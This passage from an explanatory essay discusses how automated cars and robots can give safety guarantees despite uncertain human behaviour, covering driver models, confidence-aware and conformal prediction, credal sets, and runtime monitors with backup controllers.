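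Suppose another car cuts in 6 metres ahead, travelling 5 m/s more slowly. A model driver who reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 7.1 metres to match its speed, so the collision counts as unpreventable. If the model driver reacts in half a second, 4.6 metres is enough, and the same collision counts as preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found that results depend on the driver model and on how testers reduce a traffic situation to a few numbers. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes one of several candidate driver models, the Fuzzy Safety Model, in which the driver brakes early and gently when trouble seems likely.

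RSS assumes limits on what other people will do, while the regulation's driver model sets a standard for the self-driving car. Both leave out some emergencies that can kill people.

Real drivers often break the rules that such models expect of them. In German traffic recordings, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers kept less than the safe distance about 8% of the time. Roughly one lane change in four left too small a gap to the vehicle behind, in both German and Chinese data. The study found many more violations than earlier work because it allowed for drivers' reaction time. In 14.3 million data points from Waymo recordings, *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that over half of drivers kept the distance rule strictly and most of the others broke it only slightly.

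These figures measure distance, so they don't test an assumption about how hard people brake. They matter when a driver cuts in front of an AI car. This can leave a gap smaller than d through no fault of the AI car, in which case the proof no longer rules out a collision. A designer who left close cut-ins out of Σ would be wrongly assuming that a common event never happens.

### Where a person can get to

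It takes less trust to assume that people stay within physical limits than to assume that they follow rules of conduct. A person's *reachable set* contains every position she could get to within a given time, and calculating it may require only her current position and top speed. In a crowd, though, these sets can cover the whole floor and leave a robot nowhere to go.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that avoids a smaller region when its behavioural model has been predicting the person well, and a larger one when it has been predicting badly. The model is the noisily rational formula, in which β usually stands for how reliably someone picks the best action. Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as the robot's confidence in the model. The robot considers about ten values of β and updates their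 probabilities each time it observes the person move.

In a simplified case with two confidence values, suppose a woman seems to be walking to a door. With high confidence, the model gives her next step towards the door a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest among three other directions. With low confidence, it gives all four directions 0.25. The robot starts out 90% sure that the high-confidence version is right, so it gives a step towards the door a probability of about 0.84. If she then steps sideways twice, its belief in the high-confidence version falls to 14% and the probability of a step towards the door falls to 0.34, so the robot has to keep clear of more of the room.

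The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying near them. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. The drone that adjusted its confidence almost always kept a safe distance. Drones with a fixed high or low confidence came closer to people and took longer to reach their goal. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adjusting drone was several seconds faster.

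The method assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot, and the people in these recordings couldn't react because the drone was added later. The human model allows only for standing still or walking at about 1 metre per second, so someone who runs can leave the predicted region even when confidence is at its lowest.

The collision estimate is also optimistic. To save time, the robot uses the highest risk at any single moment as its estimate for the whole flight. If the risk were 1% at each of ten moments, independently, the true risk for the flight would be 9.6%, but the robot would estimate 1%. Fisac and colleagues argue that risks at neighbouring moments are closely related and that the robot keeps replanning. Both points make the estimate more reasonable, but the true risk can still be higher.

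A robot also can't predict a person's first surprising move from her recent behaviour. If she has walked straight for ten seconds, the robot is confident in its prediction, so the region where it expects her to be is narrow when she turns. Fisac and colleagues give older observations less weight, which keeps the robot from becoming too certain. Faster updates would shorten the robot's delay in responding to a surprise, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses specialised hardware to speed them up. A designer can also use the narrow region to choose a route and the full reachable set to decide when the robot must brake.

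### Regions drawn from past errors

*Conformal prediction* doesn't require a theory of how people decide. It uses a record of how wrong a predictor has been to draw a region around its next prediction. For a robot that predicts where people will walk, the steps are:

1. Run the predictor on $n$ walks that it wasn't trained on, and record its largest error on each walk.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
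3. Take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as a radius, where α is the acceptable chance of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up.

The next person will then stay within that radius of her predicted path for the whole walk with probability at least 1 − α. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the robot uses the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the robot stays more than 0.8 metres from the predicted path.

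If the next walk is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the radius. Statisticians call the underlying assumption *exchangeability*, which means that the order in which the walks happened carries no information.

The argument does not require the predictor to be interpretable or accurate, because a predictor with larger errors gets a larger radius. This makes the method attractive for neural networks. But even when the assumption holds, guaranteeing a very low miss rate takes a lot of data. A miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded walks. With fewer, the rank is higher than the number of recorded errors, and the rule returns an infinite radius.

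The 95% is also an average, both over people and over possible sets of past walks. If 5% of the people in a building are children, the region could miss every child and still meet the target. A robot that keeps using one unlucky set of walks may get less than 95% coverage. With 99 walks, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

The assumption fails when people react to the robot. Suppose researchers record people near a slow robot and calculate a radius of 0.8 metres. When the robot uses this radius to plan a faster route, people step back from it, and the predictions of their positions become wrong. The researchers can record new walks and recalculate the radius, but the robot then changes its route again.

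Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. They simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, and deliberately used a predictor that ignores this reaction. The region was supposed to contain her path 90% of the time. When they calculated the radius once and kept it, coverage fell to nearly zero. When they recalculated it after each change of plan, coverage was also nearly zero in the early rounds and then recovered. (A pedestrian outside the region has not necessarily been hit. In a second simulation, with drones, no method caused a collision.)

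Their remedy is to enlarge the radius before each change of plan:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta_T \times (\text{largest change in the car's controls})$$

Here $q$ is the radius calculated from the latest data, and $\beta_T$ limits how far a change in the car's behaviour can move the pedestrian. If $q$ is 0.5 metres, the car's commanded speed changes by at most 0.2 m/s, and $\beta_T$ is 1.5 metres per m/s, the new radius is 0.8 metres. This version kept coverage at the target, and its radius shrank from a conservative starting value to about 0.78 metres.

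The guarantee now depends on $\beta_T$ and on an initial radius that is known to be safe. $\beta_T$ is a small human model of how strongly people react, so it brings back the kind of behavioural assumption that conformal prediction was supposed to avoid, though an auditor can at least read it. The researchers suggest estimating $\beta_T$ from data, but their proof requires a true upper limit.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) instead recalibrate repeatedly, changing the radius gradually until it settles, just as retraining can settle when predictions influence behaviour. With three simulated vehicles and a target miss rate of 10%, calibrating once led to a miss rate of 40.4%. Repeated calibration reduced this to 11.0%, or 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor.

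With two vehicles, calibrating once made the region too large instead. It missed only 0.3% of the time against a target of 15%, and the vehicles sometimes got stuck. So a designer can't assume that reactions will make an old region too small. It also may not settle. In the three-vehicle test, the version without retraining began to drift again when the researchers ran it for longer.

A third approach is to limit how much a change can reduce coverage. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the loss depends only on how far the distribution of errors moves. If the probability of every event involving the errors changes by at most 10 percentage points, a 95% region still has at least 85% coverage. People can therefore change their behaviour without weakening the guarantee, as long as the predictor's errors stay about the same size. *When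 Environments Shift* (2026) also combines planning with a version of conformal prediction designed to withstand changed conditions. But somebody still has to justify the limit on the change, and data from before the change isn't enough to do that.

### Ranges of probability

A designer who knows something about how likely a behaviour is, but not enough to give it a single probability, can use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The verifier then uses the worst-case distribution in that set.

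For example, in the pedestrian program, the probability that a woman disregards the signal and hasn't seen the car is 0.04, assuming the two are independent. If the designer drops that assumption but keeps the estimate of 0.1 for not seeing the car, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The verifier uses 0.1, so the proof holds however the two are related.

ARIA wants one framework to hold "both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty". Bayesian uncertainty is expressed as a probability, while Knightian uncertainty cannot be given one. At the crossing, tyre grip might have a well-measured distribution, while the link between inattention and disobedience has only a range. Using only probabilities would force a designer to invent a figure for the link, and using only worst cases would discard the tyre measurements.

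The limits of a range can also be wrong. If the true chance of not seeing the car is 0.2, the upper limit of 0.10 is too low. Wide ranges can also make a proof useless. Suppose an accident happens only if five things go wrong, and the probability of each could be up to twice the designer's best estimate. The probability of the accident could then be up to 32 times her best estimate.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, applies sets of distributions to learning. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete hypotheses, and its usual guarantees assume that one of them is true. No practical list will contain a complete and true description of a person. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial, such as "she waits whenever the signal is red", which leaves open what she does on green. The learner treats it as the set of all distributions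 that fit the description, and prefers plans with the best worst-case expected result. The theory also includes a rule for updating these sets so that new evidence doesn't make the learner abandon a plan it had good reason to choose. This addresses the lack of complete descriptions of people, but a designer still needs another way to find out which partial descriptions are true.

### A monitor and a backup

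Since any of these sets may turn out to be wrong, the system should check them while it runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the relevant parts of a world model should be "auditable or monitorable at run time". *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), an article from the University of York, adds that a system that detects a broken assumption must also work out what the change means for safety.

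A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks whether people are behaving as the proof assumes. If their behaviour falls outside the allowed set, a simpler *backup controller* takes over and does something with a known effect, such as braking.

RSS already includes a rule of this kind. Whenever the gap falls below $d$, the AI car must brake at $b$ or harder once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives machine-checkable versions of these rules and describes how they can guide a car as it drives. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) warns that such responses can be "quite harsh" for comfort and fuel use.

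This rule checks the gap but not the assumption about the other driver. For example, the AI car follows at 25.4 metres because it assumes the driver ahead won't brake harder than 5 m/s². If she brakes at 8 m/s², a monitor can measure this, and a backup can brake the AI car at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². The AI car then stops in time, provided the backup takes over within about 1.3 seconds of the end of the normal response time.

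The backup works only because the designer held some braking capacity in reserve. The original proof assumed braking at 4 m/s², half of what the brakes could achieve. On ice there may be no such reserve, and the monitor would only report a collision that the car could no longer avoid. Hard braking also relies more on the driver behind, who may be following too closely.

Some changes are too gradual to show up in one event. To detect them, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* suggests a running test. After each walk, the system calculates what share of the errors so far are at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, this share is 5% or less about one time in twenty, and three times in a row about one time in 8,000. Three such results in a row are a good reason to slow down and collect new data. But the test will give false alarms if it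 runs for long enough, and it can't undo what happened before an alarm.

### What the predictor does and what the check does

A monitor and a backup let a designer use an unreadable predictor without making the whole guarantee depend on it. Suppose a neural network watches people in a hospital corridor and predicts their paths. Conformal prediction turns each path into a region that a person leaves on 5% of walks, and the robot plans a route that never enters the region. If she leaves it, a monitor notices and the robot brakes. The probability of a collision is then at most

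$$P(\text{she leaves the region}) \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{she leaves the region})$$

The hospital can measure the second factor separately. If staff leave the predicted region on purpose in 3,000 trials and the robot never hits anyone, the 95% upper limit on that factor is about 0.001. Multiplying that limit by 0.05 gives a risk of 0.00005 per walk, or one in 20,000.

Now suppose people react to the robot and leave the region on 40% of walks. The risk rises to 0.0004, and would reach only 0.001 even if they left every time. The network's mistakes therefore weaken the guarantee by a limited amount, and mostly slow the robot down by making it brake more often. If the risk limit is 0.001 or higher, the proof needs no assumption about the network. For a lower limit, the proof also needs a bound on how often people leave the region.

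An auditor can examine the list of past errors, the monitor's rule, the braking distance and the trials without having to examine the network. The trials deserve the closest look because staff who step out on purpose may do so more slowly or predictably than a visitor who trips. If real departures are more dangerous than staged ones, the figure of 0.001 is wrong, and so is the guarantee that depends on it.

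A proof checker can check a proof before anyone relies on it, but a monitor can check whether a person stays within the set of allowed behaviours only as she acts. A system that relies on a monitor therefore needs an action that is still safe after she has left the set. A robot can usually brake, but a chatbot can't take back a message that a patient has read.

Monitoring can still help with advice when the harm builds up slowly. If pharmacy records show that a patient is collecting tablets twice as fast as the chatbot's recommended dose requires, the system can stop advising her and alert a pharmacist. That might catch a gradual overdose, but it would be too late for a single fatal dose.
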